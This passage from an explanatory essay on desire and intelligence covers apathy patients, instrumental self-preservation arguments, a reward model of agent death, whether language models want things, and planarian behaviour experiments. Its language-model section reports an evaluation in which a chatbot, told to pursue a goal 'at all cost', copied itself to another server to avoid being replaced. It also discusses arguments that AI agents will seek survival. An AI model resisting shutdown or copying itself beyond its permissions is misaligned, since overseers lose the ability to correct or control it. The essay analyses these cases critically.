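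In *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) describe the reverse case in LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide who came out of a coma after a cardiac arrest with no drive and, by his own account, a completely empty mind. They tested him three times over three years.

| Test (typical score) | 4 months | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with patterns (100) | Not tested | 99 | 92 |
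| Verbal intelligence (100) | Not tested | 79 | 84 |
| General cognitive ability (140) | 111 | 124 | 127 |
| Card sorting, rules found (5) | Not tested | 2 | 3 |

Between the second and third tests, LD's ratings for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent. He went shopping, chose films to watch and said he had started to dream again. But his test scores barely changed, and he still needed help to plan anything complicated.

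The salesman regained his reasoning but not his drive, while LD regained much of his drive but not his planning. Riveros and colleagues also cite a patient with damage to the lower part of the pallidum who lost only his drive, and another with damage to the upper part who had trouble with planning and mental control but kept his drive. This is the double dissociation Teuber asked for. The evidence comes from very few people, though, and a third patient, with damage to the lower pallidum, became hopeless and guilty instead of blank. LD's brain damage was also widespread, so it is unclear which part caused which problem.

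At four months, LD had so little initiative that the researchers could complete only part of the early testing. A test can measure intelligence only if the person takes it, and Legg and Hutter's formula has the same difficulty. These patients' scores therefore show what they can do when other people supply the goal.

### Missing desires, or desires that fail to start action

Habib's other main patient, a 64-year-old retired police officer, seemed to have no desires. He made no plans. He never asked for food, even when nobody had fed him for more than a day, and he ate dishes he used to dislike as contentedly as his favourites. Perhaps he no longer wanted anything, or perhaps he still wanted food but the desire didn't lead him to ask for it.

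In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Liane Schmidt and her colleagues studied thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit and thirteen unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, which makes movement slow and difficult. In one task the patients squeezed a handgrip as hard as the researchers told them to, and in another they could win different sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured how well the patients' skin conducted electricity, which rises with emotional arousal.

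Both groups adjusted their grip equally well when told how hard to squeeze, and their skin responded similarly to the money. But the patients with auto-activation deficit, unlike those with Parkinson's, squeezed no harder for large sums than for small ones. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of a reward.

On this interpretation, something like a desire survives, but it no longer affects what the person does. Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois hold a similar view. According to *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, they think the patients still process the emotional side of a situation but cannot properly link a reward to the behaviour that would earn it. Habib also thinks the patients' emotions don't lead to action, though he suspects those emotions are duller than before.

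The skin measurements are inconclusive. Arousal can be pleasant, unpleasant or neither, so a response to a large sum might show only that the patient noticed it was large. The patients were also compared with people who have Parkinson's, many of whom are apathetic themselves. And the patients' own accounts count against treating the responses as signs of desire. The professor said he did things "just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm", and ate only on principle.

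How much these patients want therefore depends on the theory of desire one accepts. In Mogensen's terms, the professor had a behavioural desire to teach his class but no attitudinal desire to, and he was like this about nearly everything. On Spurrett's account, the patients in the experiment had no working preference for more money over less, at least in how much effort they made. If an attitudinal desire is a positive reaction to something, even one that doesn't lead to action, their skin responses are weak evidence that they still had some attitudinal desires.

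Nobody has shown that these patients want nothing. They do what people ask, and some develop compulsions. One of Laplane's patients felt he absolutely had to keep counting until he reached a multiple of nine. On the functional view, that is a desire. However, *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire*, a talk on whether machines could have welfare, notes that many philosophers deny that satisfying certain compulsions is good for a person.

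Auto-activation deficit still comes much closer than suicidal despair to intelligence without desire. Adults with the condition can go on solving problems after losing most of their motivation, but this doesn't show that they could have become intelligent without it. The professor had spent decades learning his subject because he cared about it, and he kept what he had learned after he became ill. A creature that had never wanted anything might never have learned much, so intelligence could still depend on desire to develop.

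### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues more generally, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and final goals as independent, like axes at right angles. An extremely intelligent machine might have the only final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach, or of making as many paper clips as possible.

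Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The orthogonality thesis is hard to deny on that definition, because a mind can apply this skill to silly ends as well as sensible ones. Hume would have agreed. Kantians would object that a being that reasoned well enough would see that some ends are not worth having, but they are using a richer notion of reason than Bostrom's.

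The words "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allow for some exceptions. A mind too simple to have the concept of death cannot want to die, and a machine that wanted above all to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only which combinations of intelligence and desire are possible, so it would still be true if clever people tended to want different things from other people, as the Swedish conscription studies suggest at least for suicidal acts.

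It does not support the idea of an intelligent being with no goals, because it assumes that the intelligence serves some goal. It does imply that an intelligent being need not want to survive as an end in itself, though it might want to survive for the sake of something else.

### Survival as a means to other ends

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would try to protect itself, because it could not achieve the goal if it no longer existed. Bostrom made a similar argument, as did the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Hinton said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals we gave it.

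Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied in the same essay that people don't work like this. If you ask someone to get you a cup of coffee, they don't try to accumulate all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them. This is a good reply to the idea that an intelligent agent will pursue survival without limit, but a weaker reply to the basic argument, since someone fetching coffee still looks both ways before crossing the road.

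The argument is limited because survival helps an agent achieve a goal only while the agent is still needed. A mother who wants above all to keep her children safe may knowingly die for them. A machine that wanted only to finish one calculation would have no reason to go on existing once it had finished and done any checking it wanted to do.

For the same reason, the argument doesn't show that people who want to die are unintelligent. Hans, Boonin's unhappy teenager, has reasons to live, but he also wants his misery to stop and doesn't see how staying alive will achieve that. An intelligent person can see that living would serve many of her desires and still think it would frustrate the strongest one. She is often mistaken, because such crises usually pass.

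Survival as a means also differs from an instinct to survive. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry argues that such instincts come from blind natural selection, and that we should not expect them in machines whose designers choose which versions to keep. He compares the development of AI to breeding domestic animals for friendliness and obedience. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because dogs and sheep do try to stay alive, though they inherited that tendency from wild ancestors, which machines don't have. Boudry's argument about instinct does not rule out Hinton's subgoal, since an agent that doesn't fear death could still work out that it needs to survive.

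### A model in which death is worth zero

Intelligence and the wish to survive can be clearly separated in a mathematical model. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study agents that choose whatever brings the most expected reward. For such an agent, death means receiving no more observations or rewards and taking no more actions.

They represent the risk of death as missing probability. Suppose that after some action the agent has a 0.6 chance of seeing a green light and a 0.3 chance of seeing a red one, and can see nothing else. The chances add up to 0.9. The missing 0.1 is the chance that it never sees anything again. In general,

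L = 1 − Σ ν(e)

where L is the chance of dying at this step, ν(e) is the probability of receiving a particular observation and reward e, given what has happened so far and what the agent has just done, and the sum covers every possible e.

An agent receives no reward after it dies, so death adds nothing to its expected total reward. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent therefore behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 forever. They then consider an agent that already knows how its environment works. If no reward is negative and some option is worth more than 0, the agent will avoid any action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action when one is available.

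A simple example, which is not theirs, shows why. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.5 at every step for as long as it lives, and that it counts each reward at nine-tenths of the value of the one before. Staying alive is then worth

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.9²) + … = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5

Death is worth 0, so the agent stays alive. Now subtract 1 from every reward. The agent gets −0.5 at each step, staying alive is worth −5, and death is still worth 0, so the same agent seeks death. (Martin and colleagues also divide the total by the sum of the weights, which is 10 here. That would give 0.5 and −0.5, and the same choices.)

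Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, because all its options get worse by the same amount. It matters here because the value of death stays the same. If the designer added a death state in which the agent also lost 1 at every step, death would be worth −10, and the agent would once again prefer to live.

The agent is equally intelligent in both versions, with the same knowledge and planning ability, so whether it avoids or seeks death depends only on how the rewards of living compare with zero. The paper opens with Hume's remark that misfortune can make life "worse even than annihilation", and the model represents that idea fairly well. The model also fits Shneidman's view that suicidal people are trying to stop pain, since the agent with negative rewards gains nothing from death except an end to its losses.

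The model leaves out a good deal about people. The agent puts everything on one scale, so it cannot have a strong wish to live and a strong wish to die at the same time, as many suicidal people do. It also counts only rewards that it receives itself. A woman who thinks about what her death would do to her daughter cares about something she won't be there to experience, and the agent's sum includes nothing like that. Adding such concerns could make living the better choice even when every day is painful. Their absence also limits what the model shows about goals. A machine that wanted less pollution in the world, and not merely to stop receiving bad news about it, could have every reason to keep going however bad the news was.

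Wanting to live doesn't guarantee that an intelligent agent will be good at staying alive, either. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that its surroundings are safe and that they carry a 10 per cent risk of death at each step. Each time it survives, it multiplies its odds of danger against safety by 0.9, so after twenty steps they have fallen from 1 to about 0.12. Only the agent's death would be decisive evidence of danger, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, ends up sure that its current course will not kill it, even if the danger is real and constant. It may still believe that some action it has never tried would be fatal.

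### Caring that starts with a body

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks that a being has goals because it has to work to survive. On his view, arguments like Hinton's get the order wrong, because they start with a being that already has goals and then works out that it had better survive.

Di Paolo belongs to the enactive school, which goes back to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They used the word "autopoiesis", or self-creation, for the way a living cell's chemical processes make the parts that carry out those same processes, including the membrane that separates the cell from its surroundings. According to Quanta Magazine, Di Paolo noticed in 2005 that a cell has conflicting needs, because it must let in matter and energy to make itself but keep the world out to remain a distinct thing. So it has to regulate what passes through the membrane depending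 on what it needs at the time. Some things are then good for the cell and others bad, and enactivists think caring begins there.

By this standard, a machine would care about its survival only if it had a body whose parts depended on one another and on the outside world, and that would fall apart if things went wrong. Di Paolo imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it practises them but overheats if it practises too much. It might ask its owner whether a task could wait until tomorrow. He says such a robot "would care more fundamentally about existing" instead of putting its owner's goals ahead of its own existence.

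People who want to die are an obvious problem for that last claim, because they have the kind of body Di Paolo describes and yet, at least for a time, do not care most about existing. An enactivist can reply that a person maintains relationships, habits and a place among other people as well as a metabolism. On the enactive approach these too can be forms of self-maintenance, and they might conflict with the survival of her body. Someone who believes that she is a burden, for example, may be trying to protect a family she regards as part of herself. This reply fits some cases, but it fits badly with Baumeister's account, in which the person wants to escape from the self. And if anything a person does can count as maintaining some part of herself, then no behaviour could count against the view, which is also the problem with Spinoza's.

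Suicide does not refute a more modest version of the claim. Perhaps only beings that have to maintain themselves can care about anything, although some come to care about things that conflict with staying alive. A desire to die would then depend on having a body that normally keeps itself going, much as deciding to end a friendship depends on having one.

But the patients with auto-activation deficit suggest that a self-maintaining body is not enough for caring. While the young woman lay on the beach, her body was presumably sweating, repairing cells and otherwise keeping her alive, but she did not move into the shade. An enactivist could say that her cells still cared, but in that sense a blade of grass also cares, which is not what people normally mean by the word. A self-maintaining body may not be necessary either. An agent of the kind that Martin and colleagues describe avoids death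 without having to maintain anything. Di Paolo would say that it doesn't really care, and on an attitudinal theory of desire he may be right, but if desire is a disposition to act, there is no reason to agree with him.

### Do language models want anything?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made this disagreement practical. They solve many kinds of problem and talk fluently about wanting things. This talk is weak evidence of desire, because they learned to produce it from text by people who did want things. On the functional view, better evidence would be a model that pursued the same outcome in different settings, by different means and without being told to. On the goal-directed account, one would also check whether it stopped when the outcome lost its value. An attitudinal desire would also require affect, and researchers disagree about how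 to look for that in a machine.

A well-known case shows that such evidence can mislead. In a lecture in July 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that learned it was going to be replaced and copied itself to another server. He took this to show that it really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine looked at transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, and found that the researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a fake company email explaining why it was being shut down and how it might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in a document from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

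So the case is not good evidence that the chatbot wanted to exist for its own sake, though it does fit Hinton's more careful argument, in which an agent protects itself because of a goal that someone else gave it. According to the essay, the chatbot was only improvising a part that the researchers had written for it. Researchers could test whether it had a desire of its own by changing the instructions. A system that protected itself only to carry out its instructions should accept being shut down when that would serve them better. If it still resisted, and kept resisting with no instructions at all, the case for a desire of its own would be much stronger. The essay concludes that AI systems show no sign of having developed goals of their own, but correcting a few misleading stories does not establish that.

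In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared language models' stated preferences with the choices they made when moving around a virtual environment or picking a topic of conversation. They also varied the costs and rewards of the options. Stated preferences and choices were often correlated, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. But the models' answers to a questionnaire about well-being changed when the researchers altered the prompts in ways that should have made no difference.

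One would expect a correlation like this if the models had preferences in Spurrett's sense, rankings that guide choice. One would also expect it if they had learned from human writing which statements go with which choices, just as an actor playing a miser will both praise money and hoard it. The instability counts against the claim that a single settled set of wants lies behind the answers. People's answers to questionnaires also shift with the wording, but the way water is described has little effect on whether a thirsty person chooses it.

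*Desire homuncularism*, a talk that develops late ideas of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, offers a reason to doubt that language models really care about anything. On this view, complex desires have to be made out of simpler ones in a being's parts. The talk compares a typical corporation with a volunteer club. The corporation still aims at profit when it replaces an employee, but the club's aims change when it gains or loses members, because they come from what the members want. The club is also harder to fool, because someone would have to deceive each member about something different, whereas altering the numbers in a spreadsheet could satisfy the corporation's goal. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a complicated model of the game but a very simple goal. The talk suggests that language models may similarly know a great deal but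 want little.

The difference is real, but it may not be the difference between wanting and not wanting. An addict with a single overwhelming craving has a narrow and easily satisfied aim, but he still wants the drug. Also, if every desire consists of simpler desires, the simplest must come from something that is not a desire. For Deacon, that is a pair of physical processes that prolong each other. If caring can start there, it is unclear why it could not start in an artificial network. According to the talk, a machine with the right organisation could care.

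Even if a language model had desires, someone might say that they were not the kind that matter to its welfare, just as a patient's compulsion to count to a multiple of nine does not matter to the patient's welfare. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* considers several ways of separating genuine desires from the rest and finds that they give the wrong results in a range of cases. It proposes two theories that it claims do better. On both theories, if an AI system can have desires, it can have genuine ones. This would not convince someone who thinks that a genuine desire has to involve conscious feeling.

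## What can a planarian do?

Unlike language models, which can talk about wanting things even if they want nothing, planarians can't report anything, so researchers have to infer what goes on inside them from their movements and body shapes. In experiments, planarians flee irritants, choose between food and darkness, and may remember where they found sugar. The experiments also show that a worm can seem to prefer a place when it is only moving in straight lines, and that some of its behaviour continues after its head is removed.

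### Body, brain and senses

Planarians are flatworms, but unlike many flatworms, such as tapeworms and flukes, they are not parasites. Those in laboratories are mostly freshwater species about a centimetre long. Reho, Lelièvre and Cadiou (2022), in *Planarian nociception*, describe their anatomy. A planarian has no body cavity, and it feeds through a muscular tube that it pushes out from the middle of its underside. Two eyespots on the head detect light. The edge of the head senses chemicals and touch, in some species with a pair of ear-like flaps. Planarians are most active in the dark.

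A planarian's brain has two lobes joined by a bridge. Two nerve cords run from it along the length of the belly, joined by cross-links like the rungs of a ladder. Sensory neurons branch off the cords all along the body, so a worm without a head still has much of its nervous system.

Inoue, Hoshino and colleagues (2015) estimate in *Planarian shows decision-making behavior in response to multiple stimuli* that a planarian 8 millimetres long has 20,000 to 30,000 neurons in its brain. Other estimates are about half that, but even those far exceed the 302 neurons of the much-studied roundworm *C. elegans*. Like vertebrate neurons, planarian neurons communicate mostly by chemical signals, including many of the same ones, such as dopamine and serotonin. This is why pharmacologists test drugs on planarians, though a chemical may have a different function in a worm than in a mammal.

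Planarians are best known for regrowing lost parts. Stem cells throughout the body can replace every kind of tissue, and even a small piece can grow into a complete worm. A beheaded planarian grows a new head, with a working brain, in about a week. Researchers can therefore test the same worm intact, without its head, and with a new brain.

### Escaping from harm

Nociception is the detection and processing of harmful stimuli by nerves. It differs from pain, which is an unpleasant experience, and an animal could have nociception without feeling anything.

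An undisturbed planarian glides by beating tiny hairs on its underside against a layer of mucus, and its body hardly changes shape. When something harms it, it may switch to a gait called scrunching, in which its muscles alternately stretch and shorten the body. The worm anchors its tail to push forward, then anchors its head to pull the rest of its body forward. *Pharmacological or genetic targeting of Transient Receptor Potential (TRP) channels* reports that acid, heat and amputation can all trigger scrunching.

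Scrunching looks much like peristalsis, another muscular gait, which planarians use when the hairs on their underside stop working. Researchers tell the two apart by rhythm, speed, how much the body changes length, and how unequal the stretching and shortening phases are. A worm moving by peristalsis can still start to scrunch, so scrunching isn't just what planarians do when they can't glide.

Reho, Menger and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral and pharmacological characterization of planarian nociception*, measured how scrunching depends on the strength of an irritant. They put single worms of the species *Girardia dorotocephala* in dishes containing AITC, the substance that makes mustard and wasabi pungent, and filmed them for five minutes. They left out the first minute, when the worms made many movements that were hard to classify. In plain water the worms spent 0.1 per cent of the remaining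 time scrunching. In 25 micromoles of AITC per litre (μM) they spent 27 per cent, in 50 μM 83 per cent, and in 200 μM 97 per cent. The researchers fitted a standard dose–response curve to the results:

S = 96.5 ÷ (1 + (34.65 ÷ x)^3.9)

S is the percentage of time spent scrunching and x is the dose of the irritant AITC in μM. At 34.65 μM the bracket equals 2, so S is about 48 per cent, half its maximum. At half that dose S is about 6 per cent, and at double that dose it is about 90 per cent. Scrunching therefore increases with the dose, most steeply in the middle of the range.

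The response begins with TRP channels, proteins in the membranes of sensory cells that open in response to heat, cold or irritants. Humans have them too, and AITC acts on one called TRPA1. Reho and colleagues fed worms RNA that cut the activity of the TRPA1 gene by more than 70 per cent. In 50 μM AITC, the 17 worms tested glided normally and never scrunched. Another 14 worms, which ate RNA matching a gene that planarians don't have, scrunched 80 per cent of the time, so eating RNA did not by itself prevent scrunching.

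The findings on heat are less consistent. The 2022 review by Reho and colleagues describes an experiment in which planarians mostly avoided floor tiles at 32°C and stayed on tiles at 24°C. Worms whose TRPA1 gene was suppressed spent as much time on the hot tiles as on the cool ones. But when Reho and colleagues suppressed the same gene in *G. dorotocephala*, the worms avoided heat as much as before. The two experiments used different species, which may detect heat in different ways.

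Drugs that relieve pain in people also reduce scrunching. Reho and colleagues kept worms for two hours in water containing 1 μM morphine or meloxicam, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and then moved them to AITC without the drug. Each group had between 10 and 19 worms.

| AITC (μM) | Time scrunching, no drug | After morphine | After meloxicam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 26.8% | 0.9% | 9.6% |
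| 50 | 83.4% | 59.9% | 15.6% |
| 100 | 91.6% | 83.8% (within chance) | Not reported |

When the researchers added the drugs to the water with the AITC, both drugs reduced scrunching at 25 μM of AITC but not at 50 μM. The drugs may need more than five minutes to take effect.

The researchers tested heat avoidance on a track that ran from about 22°C at one end to about 34°C at the other, with 15 worms in each group. Undrugged worms spent 20 per cent of their time in the warmer part. Morphine in the water did not clearly change this, even at 20 μM. After two hours in 10 μM morphine, the worms avoided the heat more, which the researchers had not expected. With 10 μM meloxicam in the water, worms spent 58 per cent of their time in the warmer part, as if they no longer avoided it. The larger dose of 100 μM had less effect, with worms spending 43 per cent of their time there.

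The drugs may have impaired the worms' movement rather than dulled their response to harm. Scrunching depends on muscles but gliding does not, so a drug that weakened the muscles could make a worm glide instead of scrunch even if it detected the irritant as well as ever. Long exposure to the higher doses of meloxicam did make the worms move much less. Morphine also affects movement. In a 1967 experiment described in the 2022 review, a high dose made planarians glide slowly or erratically. They returned to normal speed with continued exposure and slowed again after withdrawal. Planarian neurons contain a natural opioid, but nobody has yet identified the receptors that morphine would act on.

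### Food, light, temperature and touch

Inoue and colleagues first tested how *Dugesia japonica* planarians respond to one stimulus at a time. They put liver extract at one end of a small chamber and a worm at the other. Over ten minutes, the 11 worms spent an average of 63 per cent of their time in the quarter of the chamber with the food. On the way there, 80 per cent of their movement was towards the food, compared with 49 per cent in a chamber without food. In a dish with some areas roughened by sandpaper, 10 worms spent 81 per cent of their time on the smooth areas. Planarians also move away from light and from uncomfortable temperatures.

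Headless worms failed both new tests. They spent only 9 per cent of their time near the food and 33 per cent on the smooth areas. But they moved at less than a quarter of the normal speed and often stopped, so they might have been slow to arrive rather than unable to find the way.

To rule this out, the researchers disabled the brain without slowing the worm. They injected worms with RNA that interferes with the gene for synaptotagmin, a protein that neurons need to signal to one another, and then cut off their heads. A week later the worms had new brains with very little of the protein, while the old nerve cords still had plenty. These worms moved at normal speed but no longer headed for food or settled on smooth surfaces. The same group had found earlier that such worms also cannot steer by light or temperature.

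The researchers then gave intact worms two stimuli at once. For example, food drew a worm towards one end of the chamber while light at that end drove it away. They scored each pairing with an index:

index = (worms at one end − worms at the other) ÷ all worms

Light of 400 lux, about as bright as a well-lit office, drove the worms away when presented on its own. When food competed with this light, the index was 95 per cent in favour of food, which means that 39 of every 40 worms went to the food if none stayed in the middle. Food also took priority over temperature and floor texture, light took priority over both of these, and temperature took priority over texture.

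But the ranking depended on how bright the light was. When the researchers kept the amount of food the same and raised the light to 1,600 lux, the worms went to the dark end instead. At 800 lux, each worm's track led either toward the food or toward the dark, though the worms had at first seemed to wander at random. Worms with no stimulus roamed all over the chamber. Inoue and colleagues conclude that planarians combine information from different senses before they respond.

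The cockroach in Sterelny's example, which runs from any gust of air, does nothing like this. But a fairly simple mechanism could produce the result. If food and light pull the worm in opposite directions and its brain adds up the two pulls, the worm will follow the stronger one, and when they are equal, small differences between worms will decide the outcome. The experiment varied the strength of the light but not the worms' hunger, so it doesn't show whether a well-fed planarian would tolerate less light to reach food. Nor did the researchers repeat the conflict tests on worms with disabled brains.

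In 2026, *Aluminum Chloride-Induced Planarian Model with Cognitive Impairments* reported that after 48 hours in 50 μM aluminium chloride, worms took longer to enter the feeding area of a T-shaped maze and spent less time there. This dose did not reduce how far they travelled. A planarian can therefore get worse at finding food while still moving normally, as the worms with disabled brains did.

### A preference that was not one

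Planarians in a dish gather along its walls. In *Spontaneous Behaviors and Wall-Curvature Lead to Apparent Wall Preference in Planarian*, Akiyama, Agata and Inoue (2015) attribute this to the animals' spontaneous behaviors and the curvature of the walls. That is a simpler explanation than a liking for being against something, which planarians' habit of staying under stones and leaves in ponds and streams might suggest.

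They first compared intact worms, headless bodies and severed heads. All three gathered near the walls, so the behaviour does not depend on the brain. The heads and headless bodies spent somewhat less time there than intact worms, but they also moved less far in the time available.

The researchers then looked at how the worms reached the walls. Worms placed in the middle of a dish set off in all directions, most in nearly straight lines. When they reached the wall, they turned and followed it, regardless of the angle at which they had hit it. While moving, they swayed their heads from side to side, and headless bodies did the same with their front ends. The angle of the swings varied randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of about 20 degrees.

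To see whether these habits were enough to explain the gathering, Akiyama and colleagues built a computer simulation. At each step, a simulated worm moves a fixed distance in the direction it is facing. After a random interval, it changes direction:

new direction = old direction + random swing

If a step would take a simulated worm through the wall, the program stops it at the edge and turns it closer to parallel with the wall. Nothing in the program attracts the worms to walls. With small swings, but not large ones, they still spent most of their time near the walls, much as real worms do.

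The model also predicts that worms will stay longer along the inside of a round dish than along the outside of a round pillar. The dish's wall keeps curving into the worm's path, so the worm can leave only when its head swings widely enough, whereas a worm can leave the pillar just by going straight. The researchers put a small dish inside a larger one to make a ring-shaped track, and all 10 worms they tested spent more time by the outer wall. In a separate test, worms also stayed closer to the wall in a small dish than in a large one, where the wall curves less.

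The simulation assumes that worms turn along a wall when they hit it, so it does not explain why they turn. The researchers also couldn't stop real worms from swaying, and they accept that something else may add to the effect. But the results from the headless worms and the ring-shaped track together make it very likely that most of the "preference" is a by-product of how planarians move.

The same explanation doesn't work for food. Worms that smelled liver steered towards it rather than bumping into it by chance, and they stopped steering when their brains stopped working.

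### Training with light and shock

In 1955 Robert Thompson and James McConnell reported that planarians could learn to associate a light with an electric shock. A planarian contracts when shocked. After many pairings of light and shock, they said, their worms contracted more often when the light came on, before the shock.

In 1959 McConnell and two colleagues reported that trained worms remembered their training after losing their heads and growing new ones. He later reported that untrained worms acquired the training by eating trained ones. In other experiments, injections of RNA from trained worms seemed to transfer it too.

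Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) review the later history in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*. By one count, experiments with the original method had produced 36 successes and seven published failures by 1973. One of the failures came from the laboratory of Melvin Calvin, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. By the end of the 1970s, most of the psychologists in the field, including McConnell, had moved on to other subjects without settling how to train the worms reliably.

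Kelso and colleagues repeated Allan Jacobson's version of the experiment, which had the best controls. Twelve worms received 125 trials in which a light came on for three seconds, with a shock during the last second. Another twelve received lights and shocks in random order, never together. This second group is needed because a worm that has had many shocks may become jumpy and contract at anything. The first group has learned that the light predicts a shock only if it responds to the light more than the second group does.

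Neither group learned. In Jacobson's experiment, contractions had risen by an average of 1.4 per block of 25 trials. In the new one they fell by 0.02 per block, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then tried a newer method, with 30 seconds of blue light and 24 trials over four days, on 42 trained worms and 12 controls. They also tried ultraviolet light, a second species, and a worm line from the Michigan river where McConnell probably collected his animals. None of these attempts worked. Because human observers might miss a subtle response, the researchers also used software to compare the worms' body shapes with the light on and off in the four-day experiment. The trained worms still showed no more sign of learning than the controls.

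They also checked how reliably people could score the worms' behaviour. When three observers scored the same films, all three agreed on only 28 per cent of the contractions and 15 per cent of the turns that any of them had marked while the light was on. But two of the observers agreed in 87 per cent of trials on whether a worm had contracted at the shock. People can evidently recognise a clear contraction, so the supposed responses to light were probably ordinary movement. The older studies all relied on scoring by eye, though several reported good agreement between observers.

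Kelso and colleagues leave open the possibility that planarians can learn. *C. elegans* can, with far fewer neurons, and it would be strange if several laboratories in the 1960s had all been mistaken. A group at the University of Tasmania recently reported success with the four-day method, but it used round dishes, whereas Kelso and colleagues used narrow lanes. The Tasmanian group's worms also came from Australian ponds and may have been a different species. In 2025, *Can Theta Burst Electromagnetic Fields Disrupt Learning in Planaria?* reported that planarians learned to avoid an arm of a maze where researchers had punished them.

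The claim that light and shock reliably train planarians has not held up. The claims about memory transfer depend on it, because a worm that has learned nothing has no memory to pass on to the worm that eats it.

### Sugar, dopamine and a new head

Other researchers have trained planarians with rewards. Samuel, Hakes and colleagues (2026), in *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria*, used a dish with a smooth half and a half coated in sand. Before training, 15 worms spent 57 per cent of a half-hour test on the sand. For the next 12 days, the researchers put each worm in a 10 per cent sugar solution on its less preferred surface for half an hour a day, and in plain water on its preferred one. On the thirteenth day, in a test without sugar, the worms spent 66 per cent of the time on the smooth half.

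A second group of 15 worms had the same training, but with a drug in the sugar solution that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. Fourteen of them still preferred the sand. The drug did not remove untrained worms' preference for sand. So something about the sugar training seems to change where planarians go, and dopamine seems to be involved, as in reward learning in mammals. Samuel and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, worms lost the preference for the place with sugar and then regained it.

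One reason for caution is that the study had no control group that moved between the two surfaces in plain water for 12 days. Such a group would show whether worms simply get used to a surface. The drugged worms partly serve as this control, but the drug may also have affected how they moved or explored. Another reason is that the researchers' first training schedule, which switched surfaces every 24 hours, produced no significant effect.

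The worms' initial preference also varies between studies. Inoue and colleagues found that *D. japonica* avoided rough surfaces. Reho and colleagues tested *G. dorotocephala*, from the same genus as Samuel's worms, on sand and found no significant preference in any of four set-ups with 15 to 22 worms each. If small details of the surface can change which side worms choose, they might also explain part of a shift from 43 to 66 per cent.

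Samuel and colleagues then tested whether the memory survives the loss of the brain. They cut six trained worms in half and let each half grow into a complete worm over seven days. The worms that grew from tails had entirely new brains, but they still spent more time on the smooth surface, as did those that grew from heads. There were only six worms in each group, and both results were barely statistically significant. The comparison with worms that had received the dopamine blocker doesn't add support, because Samuel and colleagues report in one place that those worms preferred sand after regrowing and in another that they preferred the smooth surface.

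The best-known modern evidence for memory after regrowth comes from a 2013 study by Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin. They used machines to train the worms and track their movements, which avoided scoring by eye. According to *Evolution of memory system‐related genes*, their planarians could remember a familiar environment for at least 14 days, about twice as long as a new head takes to grow. The worms had learned to associate food with the feel of the floor, and *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* reports that tail pieces of trained worms seemed to retain this association after growing new heads.

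Both experiments suggest that something outside the head can store the effects of experience. It might be the nerve cords, or chemical changes in other cells that influence the new brain as it grows. Nobody knows which, and the controversy over McConnell's work is a good reason to wait for other laboratories to reproduce both results.

### What a headless worm still does

A planarian without a head still moves, sways its front end and follows walls. It can also react to some harmful stimuli. Light-sensitive proteins all over a planarian's body make it contract quickly in strong ultraviolet light. Shettigar and colleagues reported in 2021 that this system can produce movement without the eyes or the brain.

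But the headless worms in Inoue's experiments could not find food, and seven of the nine went back onto a rough surface after leaving it, compared with only one of ten intact worms. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* likewise says that brainless fragments show no complex responses or internally motivated behaviour.

Samuel and colleagues report a result that is hard to reconcile with this. They cut 15 sugar-trained worms in half, put the pieces on the sand and watched them for half an hour, before anything had regrown. By the end, 27 of the 30 pieces had moved to the smooth side. At least 12 of these must have been tails, which had no brain. Of 20 pieces from untrained worms, 16 ended up on the sand. If these figures are right, a planarian's tail can tell two surfaces apart and move to the one the whole worm had preferred.

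The two laboratories used different species and surfaces, which may explain the disagreement. Samuel and colleagues also warn that pieces of a freshly cut worm may be reacting to injury, and they treat this result as supporting evidence only. Inoue and colleagues' results are more secure, because worms with disabled brains but intact bodies failed in the same way as headless ones. On present evidence, a planarian needs a brain to steer towards a better place, but probably not to flinch from harm.

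Scrunching is harder to classify. Reho and colleagues tested AITC only on whole worms, so their results don't show whether a headless planarian would scrunch in it too.

### Reproducing by tearing in two

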